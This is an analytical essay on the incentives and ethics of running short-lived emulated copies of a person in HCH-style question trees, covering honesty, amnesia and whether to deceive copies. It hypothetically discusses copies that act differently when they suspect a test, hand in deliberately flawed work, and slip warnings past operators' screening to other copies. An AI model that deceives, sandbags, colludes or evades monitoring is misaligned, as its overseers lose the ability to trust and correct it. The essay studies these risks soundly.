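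How far this applies to Hugh's copy depends on why the connected students were honest. If they were honest because they could imagine regretting a lie, the copy would lose that reason, since it wouldn't have time to regret one. A designer who used the circles test to choose a volunteer would then pick someone whose honesty was especially likely to suffer from copying. But the test may instead pick out decent people, who would still be decent after copying. The experiments are too small and their results too fragile to settle this. The most promising candidates in the laboratory may have been the three disconnected students who told the truth, because they were honest without feeling much connection to a future self.

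For most of its hour, the copy has a later self of a sort. If it lies early in the hour, it can still feel ashamed half an hour later and correct what it wrote, but it can't do this if it lies in its last sentence. Asking for a short progress report every 15 minutes would leave it time to reconsider, though each report would take time away from the work.

### What a copy could gain by lying

A copy's most common lie would probably be claiming to have done work he skipped. He might skim half his pages, write "checked", and gain half an hour's rest without ever facing the consequences. But he has already had the rest by the time he writes his report, so lying gains him nothing more. If an employee would lose $200 by admitting that he skimmed, but has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 if he lies, lying saves him $100 on average. A copy has nothing to lose either way, so even a slight preference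 for the truth should be enough to make him admit it.

He might still be embarrassed, or worry that the original's pay will suffer. Operators could ask every copy at the end which parts he had skipped, and promise that neither he nor the original would lose anything because of the answer. This wouldn't stop him from skimming, but the copy supervising him would know which pages to send out again.

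A lie could also help the original. If a city asks copies of Hugh to choose between two suppliers, and the original owns shares in one, a copy can't spend the profit but may want the original to have it. After an hour, he has far more in common with the original than Hugh usually has with himself ten years later. In the experiments, that kind of closeness was associated with honesty, but here it is a motive to lie. The designer can avoid most such cases by not asking Hugh's copies about anything in which Hugh has a stake, but that rules out some questions the designer might want to ask, such as whether the project should hire more copies of Hugh.

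The most a copy could gain by lying is a longer run. Skimming can save him at most an hour, but a false claim that gives him even a 1% chance of another year gains him nearly 88 hours on average. Feeling connected to a later self would strengthen this temptation, because the more he cares about the person he would be tomorrow, the more he wants that person to exist.

The rule that a copy's answers cannot change how long it runs would remove this motive to lie, provided the copies believed it. But some remedies for careless work weaken the rule. If good answers earn a copy more questions or a better retirement, it has a future to protect and therefore a reason to lie. Such rewards should depend only on work that somebody has checked, never on the copy's own account of how well it went.

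Sometimes a copy is tempted only to avoid giving bad news. Say the original has spent six years on a theorem and sends the proof to a copy, who finds that step 12 is false and can't be repaired. The copy will never have to face the original, but he remembers those six years as his own and may not want to spend his last hour believing they were wasted.

### Whether the dying tell the truth

Courts have long assumed that someone about to die has little reason to lie. English and American law generally excludes hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it says is true. An old exception admits dying declarations, in which a dying person says who or what is killing them. In *R v Woodcock*, an English murder case of 1789, the judge, James Eyre, explained that a person without hope of living speaks at a time "when every motive to falsehood is silenced". He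 thought the situation bound the speaker as strongly as an oath. The reasoning was partly religious, since a Christian who expected to face God soon would not want to lie just beforehand.

American federal courts allow the exception only in civil cases and homicide prosecutions. The speaker must have believed that death was imminent, and the statement must concern the cause or circumstances of that death. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), an army doctor's wife had told her nurse that her husband had poisoned her. The Supreme Court ruled that the jury should not have heard this as a dying declaration, because the evidence did not show that she had given up hope of recovery when she said it.

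Critics reply that a dying man may still want to take revenge or protect a relative, and that many people no longer fear punishment after death. The legal scholar Bryan Liang argued in 1998 that the rule also ignores medicine, because people close to death are often confused. Nobody can cross-examine them later, either. Judges seem to have accepted the rule because it sounded plausible and the victim was often the only witness, without any measurements of how often dying people tell the truth.

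Hugh's copy would think more clearly than a man who has just been stabbed, but he could still want revenge if he resented the original or the operators. He might also hope for an extension, which would make him less reliable by the court's reasoning in *Shepard*. This is an argument for a fixed ending, whereas the experiments on cooperation favoured a random one. If the designer wants a frank opinion on an uncomfortable question, the copy should probably know that nothing he says will get him more time. A random ending may be worth the risk if she wants forty careful calculations in a row.

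A weak connection to one's future self may also make people more generous. Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols reported four studies in 2013 in which people who expected to change more over time gave more to others. Three involved real donations to charity. People who see their future self as almost a stranger have less reason to save money for that self instead of giving it to someone who needs it.

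The Tibetan monastics also felt little connection to their later selves, yet they were the least willing to give up the medicine. Both results could be right. Thinking of a future self as a stranger makes it easier to give away that self's money, but it may not make someone more willing to give up time he is about to experience himself. A copy with an hour to live might gladly give away all of Hugh's money and still object to spending ten extra minutes on algebra.

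In the one direct test of whether thinking about death affects cheating, Simon Schindler and his colleagues reported in 2019 that reminders of death reduced dishonesty. They suggested that such reminders make people hold more firmly to values like honesty. That would be good news for a designer, but the result is weak evidence because it depends on the same kind of writing exercise that failed in the large replications.

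### Work that pays off after the end

In these experiments, a patient person waits for a larger reward of her own. A copy has nothing to wait for, so the test of his patience is whether he will take trouble over something that helps other people once he is gone. If he finishes his proof with fifteen minutes left, for example, he could stop there, or he could write out why each step works, which would save the copy above him an hour.

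Thinking about death probably doesn't change how people value their own later rewards. Tunney and Raybould, in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, tried to repeat an earlier result in which people who had thought about death valued the future more than people who had thought about dental surgery, but they found no effect. PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking* describes a newer study in which reminders of death also had no effect on patience.

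Thinking about death may have more influence on what people do for others. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) write that most people feel responsible for the needs of those alive today but often disregard future generations. In experiments by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012), people likewise tended to give less to others in the future than in the present, but thinking about death reversed this. The researchers concluded that thinking about death made people want to leave a lasting mark. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) found that people gave more to an environmental charity after writing about how they wanted future generations to remember them. The writing exercise seems more useful here because it doesn't depend on a reminder of death.

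People can work hard on something they will not live to see. Ulysses S. Grant, the former American president, wrote most of his memoirs while dying of throat cancer and finished them days before his death in July 1885. He had lost his money in a fraud, and the royalties supported his widow. But Grant had about a year to write, his family was with him, and his name would be on the cover.

Hugh's copy can leave a useful page of notes, but any credit for it will go to the original. An easy fix is to let each copy sign its notes with a name of its own and to tell it who will read them. Those readers are alive and waiting for the answer, so the copy doesn't have to care about people born a century from now. But a signature could backfire if it made the copy eager to look clever and reluctant to admit what it had skipped.

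Making the notes part of the job is more reliable. If the last fifteen minutes of every hour are for explaining the work, a copy doesn't need to care unusually about posterity to write something useful. The project would need a third more copies to do the same amount of checking, but the fifteen minutes are worthwhile if each explanation saves the next reader an hour.

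## How people treat experiences they will not remember

A copy's notes will outlast it, but nobody will remember how it felt to write them. Hanson compared this with forgetting a party. Sedatives and brain damage can also leave people with no memory of hours or years. Psychologists have studied how much people care about an experience they will forget, how they behave without lasting memories, and how they judge other people's past suffering. The findings may differ across these questions. For example, a man might pay nothing for an afternoon he won't remember and still treat people considerately during it.

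### A holiday followed by amnesia

In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2010) asked his audience whether they would choose the same next holiday if they knew that at the end they would lose all their photographs and take a drug that erased every memory of it. He also asks how much they would pay for it in a version from his later book, quoted by the blog *The Unreliable Narrator*. According to the website Margin Notes, most people say the holiday would lose most of its value, and some wouldn't bother to go. Kahneman was reporting his impression from conversations, not a survey.

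Some evidence suggests that people pay for memories. *What remains from vacations* (Vroegop, 2019) surveyed 1,003 people in Switzerland about a past holiday. Spending was about 21 francs a day higher for each extra point of memorability on a seven-point scale, though people may remember expensive holidays better. *Memories as Assets* (Zauberman, Ratner and Kim, 2009) found in five studies that people try to protect special memories by avoiding situations that might interfere with them and looking for reminders that will help them recall them later. A photograph can help a traveller recall a holiday, but a message from a copy could not help the original recall the copy's hour, because the original never lived through it.

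These attitudes could affect the agreement that Hugh signs before the scan. If he would pay little for a holiday he was going to forget, he may also put little value on a comfortable room for his copy, and he might give it up for a higher fee. The copy would then spend its whole life in a less comfortable one. A designer should therefore set a minimum standard of comfort that the volunteer can't trade away.

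People can misjudge how bad an experience was even when they remember it. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had 154 patients rate their pain throughout a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients' later judgements of the total pain depended heavily on the worst moment and the last three minutes, and little on how long the examination lasted. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, 2003) describes a trial that made use of this. For half of the 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the tube in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before. Kahneman says that patients treated this way go through slightly more discomfort but remember the examination as less unpleasant.

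*Living, and thinking about it*, by Kahneman and Riis, describes a study in which people's desire to repeat a holiday depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, not on how much they had enjoyed it at the time. Hugh, the original, has no memory of his copies' work. Someone who hates a job will usually refuse to do it again, but Hugh could renew his contract every year without learning that all his copies had been miserable.

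### Pain in the past and pain to come

In a case called "My Past or Future Operations", Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he needs an operation without anaesthetic. Afterwards, the staff give patients a drug that removes their memory of the last few hours. Parfit can't remember going to sleep, and the nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours.

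Many people share this preference. Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022), in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, asked adults whether they would rather have had ten painful treatments during a week they had forgotten or have one still to come. Most hoped for the ten past treatments if their memory would never return, but they were about evenly split if it would soon return. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports a larger study that used unpleasant-tasting medicine instead of painful treatments. Across two versions of the experiment, 58% hoped for ten past doses when the amnesia was permanent and 49% when it was temporary, so whether the memory would return made a fairly small difference.

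In these studies, people chose between past and future pain as well as between different amounts of pain. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the timing the same for both options. Its 325 adult participants imagined having a disease with two possible treatments: one hour of intense pain that they would remember, or ten hours that they would never remember. Only 19 of 163 people (12%) preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, compared with 55 of 162 (34%) when it was already over.

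Kahneman also asked people about a painful operation followed by amnesia, and his impression, according to Shortform's *Remembering Self*, was that many were indifferent to the pain. That is hard to reconcile with only 12% choosing the ten hours. Anyone who gave forgotten pain less than a tenth of the weight of remembered pain should have chosen the ten hours, so most people seem to have given it at least a tenth, though they may still have given it much less weight than remembered pain.

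In a second experiment, 89 adults considered only past pain, and 29 of them preferred the ten forgotten hours. Ten of those 29 said their main reason was that pain they could not remember had, in some sense, not happened to them. About a quarter of the 29 would have accepted even a hundred hours. Someone with this attitude might cheerfully volunteer to be copied, but he would be a poor choice to decide how much his copies may suffer.

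Parfit's patient might not be calm if he were a copy. He is relieved because his pain is over and he will go home. A copy that suffers until it ceases to exist never reaches that point, so its situation is more like the one in which 88% of people chose the shorter pain.

### Behaviour without lasting memories

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from a Canadian man known as K.C. Brain damage from a motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to recall any event in his life or to picture himself doing anything tomorrow. Kwan and colleagues (2012) asked him to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. His choices were about as patient and consistent as other people's, although he couldn't imagine how he would use the money or explain why he had chosen to wait. Craver and colleagues (2014) argued that patients like him understand that they have a future and care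 about it, so they are not stuck in the present.

Later studies of patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form such memories, partly support this. Patt (2024) found that these patients discounted future losses less than future gains, just as other people do. But Patt (2023) found that when people actually had to wait for their rewards, patients were more likely than others to keep choosing the delayed reward as the delay grew. The patients had chosen normally when the same kind of question was hypothetical, as it was in many such studies.

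Unlike Hugh's copy, which can picture next week in detail but won't be there, K.C. had a future he couldn't picture. His choices still show that a person can give weight to a future event without imagining how it will feel. That makes it a little more plausible that a copy could care how its answer affects other people after it ends. But K.C. was choosing money for himself, so his patience is not evidence of generosity.

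Sedatives such as midazolam offer only limited evidence about how the copy would behave, because they impair judgement as well as memory. Patients who take midazolam before a medical procedure can often talk and follow instructions, then remember nothing. Most cooperate with the staff, though some become agitated or less inhibited than usual. Hospitals tell patients not to drive or sign contracts for about a day because of the effect on judgement. If a sedated patient says something rude, it's hard to know whether he did so because he expected to forget it, because the drug had relaxed him, or because he was in pain.

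A better experiment would give people a clear-headed hour that they knew they would forget, and see how they used it. But midazolam mainly blocks memories formed after the dose and doesn't reliably erase earlier ones, so researchers can't promise a sober volunteer that he will forget the next hour.

*A Neuroeconomic Theory of Mental Time Travel* predicts that people will pay less attention to an event and rely more on habit when they are less likely to remember it. In the model, paying attention takes effort, and one benefit is a memory that can guide later decisions. A copy still has to pay attention to get its answer right, but it no longer has that benefit as a reason to do so. If the model is right, a designer should look for someone who checks every line from habit rather than only when he expects to learn something.

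### Keeping a good opinion of oneself

People often behave well when nobody is watching, partly because they want to think well of themselves. Economists call this self-signalling. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec described it by adding a term to the usual account of choice:

value of an act = value of its results + λ × value of what it reveals about oneself,

where λ is how much the person cares about that evidence. A man who goes for a run in the rain gets some exercise, and he also gets evidence that he has willpower. In the same way, checking a tedious proof tells Hugh that he is conscientious.

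In Bodner and Prelec's account, the satisfaction can come at the moment of choosing, so a copy can have it too. Memory matters more in Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's version. People forget their motives but remember what they did, so they later judge their own character by their actions. Behaving well is then partly a way to build self-confidence for later, and a copy won't exist long enough to benefit.

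Suppose that careful checking takes away 10 units of Hugh's comfort but gives him 6 units of satisfaction as he works, plus 1 unit on each of the next 30 days when he remembers it. In ordinary life he gains 36 units and loses 10, so he checks. His copy, which will not remember the work, gains only 6 and would skim if it had no other reason to be careful. If the immediate satisfaction were 12 units, both would check. These invented figures illustrate how two people who are equally conscientious in ordinary life could behave quite differently as copies.

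A copy may also learn more about itself from its choice than Hugh would from making the same choice at his desk. Hugh has years of evidence about how he works on an ordinary day, but none about how he works when he is about to stop existing. What the copy learns also applies to Hugh, who has the same character and will go on living. A copy that cares about him may be glad to discover that he is the sort of person who finishes the job.

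Living people may have another reason to behave well during an experience they will forget, because what they do can change them even if they don't remember it. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes experiments in which people chose between two smells they liked equally. The choice changed how pleasant they found the smells a week later, even when they had forgotten which one they chose. A man who lies during an evening he later forgets might likewise become slightly more willing to lie again. A copy's lie can't change the original in this way, because the two no longer share a brain.

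### Notes, reports and merged memories

A copy's work can be kept even though its memory disappears. Without notes, a series of copies would resemble a patient who can't learn from experience. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a gambling task in which some decks pay better than others. Patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the better decks. Fresh copies of Hugh could likewise all try the same tempting approach to a lemma. If it takes half an hour to find out that the approach fails, a one-line warning from the first copy would save the next 999 copies about 500 hours in total. The operators would have to add the warning to the question or use the shared memory of strong HCH.

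The original can't learn what the hour was like from notes about a lemma. He could learn it from a short personal report, and use that to decide whether to renew the agreement. The copy would also have a reader who shares its memories and has some reason to care. But at a minute each, the reports from cousin_it's tree would take Hugh about 2,100 years to read without sleep. If he read a hundred at random, each copy would have about a one in 11 million chance of reaching him, which would offer it little comfort. He could still learn from a sample that size whether most of his copies were miserable.

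The colonoscopy results suggest that a report a copy writes at the end could mislead the original. A copy that was frightened for fifty minutes and then solved its problem might describe a good hour. A copy might also hide its distress to spare the original's feelings, or exaggerate it to win better terms for later copies. Asking for a quick rating every ten minutes would avoid most memory errors, but it wouldn't stop a copy from lying.

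Merging the copy's memories into the original's would go much further, if it became possible. The copy could expect the merged person to be proud or ashamed of its work the next day, so Bénabou and Tirole's reason for behaving well would apply again. The merged person would also remember any distress, which would give Hugh a reason to object to it. But the memories of a thousand hour-long copies would add about two months of waking life, much of it perhaps spent on the same lemma. Merging might be the best way to let a volunteer find out what he had agreed to when there are only one or two trial copies, but a random sample of reports is more realistic for a large tree.

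### Suffering that leaves no memory

A designer may find it easy to ignore what the copies went through if no memory or report of it reaches anyone. Doctors made a similar mistake with newborn babies, often operating on them with little or no anaesthesia until the 1980s. They worried about the risks of the drugs, but many also believed that newborns felt little pain and would not remember it. Studies in that decade found that babies who received proper pain relief had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications. Unlike a newborn, a copy could describe its pain if someone asked.

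Philosophers had expected people to treat past and future suffering more equally when it was someone else's than when it was their own. A study by Caruso and colleagues (2008) seemed to support this. People thought they deserved 60% more pay for boring work they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but they recommended equal pay for a stranger in either case. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*. Their 302 participants read about an astronaut who had either already eaten a meal ten times or would eat it once the next day. The meal was the astronaut's least favourite for some readers and a favourite for others. The researchers did not find the expected difference between judgements about oneself and judgements about someone else. In earlier work, they had suggested that people who know enough about another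 person's situation imagine themselves in it and apply their own preferences.

The astronaut's memory lapse was momentary, and nobody seems to have tested how people judge pain that someone else will never remember. But if Greene and colleagues are right, a designer who puts himself in the copy's place could become less fair. He may imagine being Parfit's patient, who is relieved that it is over, but the copy never had that relief.

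The number of copies makes such a mistake serious. If 1% of the copies in cousin_it's tree panicked for ten minutes each, the panic would total more than 200 years. No living person would remember it, and the designer might see only a good answer to the top question.

The designer should set limits on distress before the first copy runs, when he may be less willing to accept it. People in Shardlow and colleagues' study were much less willing to accept ten hours of forgotten pain when it was still to come. *Future bias in action* (Latham, 2020) suggests that people discount past suffering partly because they can't change it, although many still discounted it when they imagined that they could. Nobody can help yesterday's copies, but tomorrow's will probably feel much the same if they start from the same saved state and do the same work. Operators should therefore present yesterday's ratings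 to the designer as a forecast for tomorrow, while he can still change the room, the task or the length of the run.

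## Whether to tell a copy what it is

A designer could try to spare copies distress by not telling them that they are copies. Hugh would sit down after breakfast in what looked like his own study, find a lemma in his inbox and get to work, and the operators would end the run before he noticed anything odd. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that tries out different states of mind on an emulation called Emma and finds that she does routine office work best when she thinks she has had a nap and is just back from holiday. They use the story to argue that such treatment would be deeply wrong. But a rested person with no worries probably does work well, so a designer would be tempted to deceive copies in this way.

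### Four ways to handle the news

The most direct option is to tell the copy everything at the start. When it wakes up, it reads on a screen what it is, how long it will run and how many others there are. Nobody deceives the copy, but it has to absorb all this during the hour it is supposed to spend working.

If Hugh agrees before being copied, he learns everything in advance and has time to think, so his copy wakes up knowing that it might find itself in the room. The copy still has to learn that it is the copy, because Hugh also expected to get up from the scanner and go home, but it already knows the arrangement.

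It is hard to convince a copy that it is living an ordinary day if the original signed an agreement before the scan. A copy that remembers signing a contract will look for signs that the copying has happened. To avoid this, the operators would have to scan Hugh before telling him what the scan was for, then ask the original for permission afterwards, which the copy would not know about.

Standing consent is a compromise in which Hugh agrees that the operators may sometimes put him in situations he can't tell from reality, without telling him when. Hanson expects ems to accept this, and he expects each simulation to usually serve several purposes at once. American federal rules allow something similar for some brief, harmless experiments on adults. They exempt these experiments from most of the usual requirements, but if one involves deception, the participants must agree beforehand that the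 researchers may mislead them.

Standing consent could unsettle the original too. Suppose the operators run a thousand copies of Hugh through a simulated but ordinary Tuesday. Elga's rule implies that anyone who wakes up that morning with Hugh's memories should be almost certain that he is a copy. The original would reach the same conclusion, and might not bother to pay his bills. He could be sure again that he was the original only after living longer than any copy was due to run, so the problem would be minor if runs lasted a day but serious if they lasted a year.

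### Whether suspecting a test makes a copy loyal

If Hanson is right that ems are more loyal and reliable when they suspect they are in a simulation, a designer could get careful work from Hugh by leaving him unsure whether his task is real.

But an em has a selfish reason to pass a test only if it will still be around to benefit, and most of Hanson's ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. Suppose that careful work costs a copy 6 units of comfort and is worth 10 to him if somebody needs the answer. He thinks there is an even chance that the task is only a test. An em who would gain 20 units in future work by passing the test can expect

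0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15

units from being careful, so he takes the trouble. A copy that ends in an hour gains nothing by passing, so it can expect only 5 units, and it skims. Without the suspicion it would have expected 10 and done the work. The figures are invented, but they show how suspecting a test could make a short-lived copy less reliable. A designer could restore the motive by making the copy's retirement depend on the result, at the price of giving it a reason to lie.

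Good behaviour under suspicion is also weak evidence of good character. Bradley and Saad compare Emma to a prisoner, who may obey the rules to get out sooner without caring about the prison's aims. Emma's company wants to know how she would act if she were free, so it repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped. After releasing her, it might want to keep her somewhat unsure whether she is still in training, to discourage her from misbehaving. Bradley and Saad argue that deceiving someone as intelligent as Emma for long would take many lies, even about her apparent relationships.

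Suspicion could also distort a copy's advice. If he thinks that examiners will read his opinion of the city council's favourite project, he may write what he thinks the examiners want, which would be less useful to the council than his honest opinion.

### Why concealment is fragile

An ordinary day is hard to fake. If Hugh tried to ring his sister, somebody would have to answer convincingly. Hanson thinks filling a virtual world with active, intelligent characters would usually be too expensive, so the study would probably have no working phone, email or visitors. A person from a world where copying was common might also check his records, since Hanson expects ems to record their lives and to want a reliable history of when they were copied. Even if the study were perfect, the wording of the question might show that it was part of something larger.

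Suppose the operators do well and each copy has only a 1% chance of noticing. If the copies notice independently, the chance that at least one of n copies does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With ten queries per copy, a tree of three levels contains 111 copies, and the chance that at least one notices is about 67%. A fourth level raises the total to 1,111 copies and the chance to more than 99.99%. In cousin_it's tree of ten levels, about 11 million copies would notice. For even a 50% chance that none did, the operators would have to reduce each copy's chance of noticing to about one in 1.6 billion.

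Copies of one man may not notice independently, however. Suppose all 1,111 copies sit in the same virtual study, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake Hugh would always spot, such as the presence of a book he lent to a friend last month. Then there is a 1% chance that every copy notices, and otherwise none do. On average about 11 copies still notice, but the failures come all at once and could ruin the whole answer.

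A copy that finds out what it is can also warn the copy above it through its answer. If the copy at the top of cousin_it's tree asks its ten questions one at a time and the first answer contains a warning, it can repeat the warning in the other nine questions. Those nine branches together contain 999,999,999 copies. The operators could screen the messages, but Hugh could get past the screening by alluding to something only another Hugh would recognise.

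A copy that discovers the deception might stop work, which would at least be easy to see, or use its answer to protest or ask for more time. More seriously, it might keep quiet and hand in careless work or a deliberately flawed proof, and the copy above would have no reason to suspect either.

Discovering the deception would also make the copy doubt anything else the operators had told it. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that they are honest. It believes that honest operators always tell the truth about who needs an answer, and that dishonest ones do so half the time. When they tell it that a patient is waiting for the result, it is 95% sure that this is true. Once it catches them lying about the study, it is only 50% sure. Telling the copy truthfully who needs its work is one of the easiest ways to motivate it, and a designer who conceals the copy's situation risks losing that way of motivating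 it.

Many copies who weren't told what they are would suspect something without being certain. A copy might spend twenty minutes of its hour testing the windows and give a less detailed answer as a result. A designer who saw only the answer would probably blame the question.

Concealment can waste time even if the copy suspects nothing. A copy who thinks he has all day may leave the hard part until after lunch, and the operators will end the run before he has written anything. They could give him a one-hour deadline without explaining it, but such a strange deadline would be another clue to what he is.

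### A model trained on a living person's answers

Concealment can happen without anyone choosing it if the copy is a model trained to imitate Hugh. In a comment under paulfchristiano's post on HCH, Rafael Harth divided the version of HCH that uses a prediction algorithm into separate training rounds. The first model learns to predict what Hugh says on his own. To follow Christiano's definition, Hugh would next answer questions with that model's help, and a second model would learn to predict those answers. A tree of ten levels would need ten such rounds. In every round, the examples come from the human Hugh, whose life continues after he answers.

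The model learns from answers Hugh gave while he believed, correctly, that he was an ordinary person with a future. It may therefore reproduce his patience with a tedious lemma, his interest in a new inequality and his concern for his reputation, although the model has no reputation and will stop when the answer is complete. It doesn't need to believe anything to imitate these traits.

If the operators add a line to each question saying that the reader is a copy with an hour left to run, the model will see something unlike anything in its training. One model might ignore the line and answer as Hugh does at his desk, while another might panic. Both could fit 10,000 ordinary examples equally well, so the operators couldn't tell from those examples which one they had trained. The model might also react as the real Hugh would if he read the line at his desk, probably by assuming that somebody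 was joking.

Better examples are hard to collect. If the trainers ask the living Hugh to pretend he is a copy, they will learn how he pretends. To get his real reaction, they would have to deceive him into believing he was about to end, which would be cruel. They can, however, remove other differences between his desk and the tree by giving him the same fragments of questions, the same hour and the same bare room as a copy gets. The main remaining difference would then be his beliefs about himself.

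Leaving out the line that tells the copy what it is seems better for the quality of the answers, because the Hugh in Christiano's definition is a man at his desk.

Not telling a model what it is wrongs someone only if the model is a person, since otherwise nobody holds a false belief. *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, discusses the danger that an AI will model people in enough detail to create people who can suffer. It observes that such a model will be a model of someone who doesn't believe he is a model. If the model is a person, its makers have deceived him as thoroughly as if they had built the fake study, even though they told no lies. The article adds that not knowing what makes a program a person is no reason to conclude that a particular model isn't one.

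### What patients suggest about bad news

Doctors face a similar choice with patients who have incurable cancer, and many say little about life expectancy because they fear causing distress. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Coping with Cancer, an American project that enrolled patients with advanced cancer between 2002 and 2008 and followed them until they died.

An analysis published in 2008 covered 332 patients, who lived for a median of 4.4 months after joining the study. About 37% remembered discussing with a doctor what care they would want if they were dying. Of these, 8.3% had major depression, compared with 5.8% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a threefold increase in the odds of depression. Patients who had talked about dying reported no more worry and had planned much more. For example, 63% had completed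 a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 29% of the others. In the last week of life, 1.6% of them were on a ventilator, compared with 11% of the others.

A 2015 analysis of 590 patients from the same project covered being told how much time is left, which is closer to what a copy would hear. About 71% wanted to know, but only 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Patients who remembered an estimate typically expected to live another 12 months, while the others who were willing to guess typically expected 48. The median survival was 5.4 months. Those who remembered an estimate were sadder than the rest, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age, health and other factors. These patients were no more anxious, and their relationships with their doctors were just as good.

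These results are encouraging, but nobody assigned patients at random to hear the news. Doctors may have spoken mainly to people who seemed able to bear it, and patients who didn't want to know may have avoided the conversation. Some who heard it may have forgotten. The interviews also took place at varying times afterwards, so they would miss panic that passed within an hour, which is as long as many copies would exist.

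Other studies are less encouraging. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients* reports a survey of 201 patients in Chile, about half of whom knew that their cancer was incurable. Those who knew were more distressed and depressed, though the survey can't show which came first. *Elements of End-of-Life Discussions Associated With Patients’ Reported Outcomes* followed 200 people with lung cancer and found no link between any topic their oncologists had discussed and the patients' later well-being or the care they received, which makes even the benefit for planning less certain.

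van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed emotional effects. In one of these studies, of 86 men, those who remembered a full discussion were less depressed. But when the oncologist reported a full discussion, men who thought their outlook was worse were also more anxious. The way a doctor breaks the news seems to matter. In a small Italian experiment, healthy women who watched a filmed consultation found the doctor more supportive if he offered reassurance. Hugh could do this for his own copies by recording the message himself before the scan.

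Preparation may also help. According to *Dementia risk communication*, most studies have found no short-term psychological harm from telling healthy volunteers that a test showed signs of Alzheimer's disease, when the researchers had first educated and screened them. But these volunteers were highly motivated and did not receive a precise risk within a set time, whereas a copy would learn the exact minute it would end. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* reports that some of the most promising results came from a programme that kept checking whether patients were ready for more information. Both findings favour getting the person's agreement before the copy is made, rather than telling the copy through a message on a screen.

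Knowing what it is could also affect a copy's work without upsetting it. Telling people they carry a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease causes little depression or anxiety, according to *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*. But some studies found that people who learned this rated their memories as worse and did worse on memory tests. A copy told only that it is a copy might similarly start to doubt its own reasoning. The operators should also tell it how well earlier copies have done, if they did well.

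### Deception and debriefing

The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets researchers deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. It forbids deception about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. This explanation, called debriefing, corrects false beliefs and gives participants back some control over how others use their data.

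Operators can't debrief a copy after it has ended. They could tell it the truth in its last ten minutes and ask whether they may use its answer, but that would give it terrible news with little time to get used to it. Telling the original instead would help only if he counts as the copy's later self. Bradley and Saad point out that a generous gift to a stranger can't make up for stealing from you. Likewise, if the copy is a separate person, an apology to the original can't make up for wronging the copy.

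The operators could save the state of each deceived copy and restart it later for a debriefing. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests saving the states of early AI systems in the same way, so that people can compensate them when safety is less pressing. Debriefing every copy in cousin_it's tree for ten minutes would take about 21,000 years of running time, which is less than 1% of the time the copies spend working. For copies that run for an hour, a debriefing would add about 17% to the running time. The larger difficulty is that a copy that has learned the truth may want to go on living after the debriefing.

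The best argument for concealment is that it spares copies distress. Suppose full disclosure upsets each of 1,111 copies for twenty minutes, while concealment upsets only the 1% who notice, for forty minutes each. Disclosure then causes about 370 hours of distress in total, and concealment about 7. A designer who counted only distress would choose concealment. That choice deserves serious consideration, because many people would prefer not to know that they had an hour left.

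One reply is that copies who don't know what they are also lose something. A copy might have wanted to write to his sister or refuse the work, and he can't use a right to stop if he doesn't know there is anything to stop. The comparison also leaves out other options. Starting the copies from the saved state of one that has already adjusted may avoid most of the 370 hours without anyone lying.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. They add that consent isn't always enough, particularly if someone has engineered it or if one unusually compliant person is copied into a huge exploited workforce. They also propose that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. A copy that doesn't know it is a copy can't make that judgment. A designer could tell a few trial copies everything and ask whether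 they are glad to exist. Their approval would not be enough, though, because Bostrom and Shulman would also avoid creating a miserable mind that approved of its creation.

Bradley and Saad are more pessimistic about consent. Emma can't consent to the process that shapes her into someone who consents, and her consent can't be informed while the company is deceiving her. They also want stronger evidence of consent when the treatment would normally do serious harm and mainly benefits others, as with giving a kidney to a stranger. Hugh doesn't have the first problem, because he exists before the copying and can refuse it. Standing consent also partly solves the problem of deception, if he understands what sort of deception he is accepting. But he may change his mind once he is in the study, and nobody can ask him then without ending the deception.

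Saad (2023) writes in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that simulated experiments might be more ethical than real ones, for instance because participants could consent. He also suggests using simulated subjects that are not conscious. An emulation of Hugh probably would be conscious, so the operators would have to rely on his consent.

### Which option suits which task

A designer can first ask whether the copy might be a person. If it is a trained model and there is good evidence that it isn't a person, the operators can leave its questions as they were in training, without telling it what it is. If it may be a person, they should treat withholding that information as concealment, and use the model only if the living Hugh agreed to the concealment beforehand and every state is saved for later debriefing.

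For an emulation, the choice depends mostly on whether knowing the truth would spoil the task.

| Task | What to tell the copy | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| First trial runs | Agreement before copying, then everything on waking, with company and no work to do | Copies that stay distressed after weeks, in which case the project should stop |
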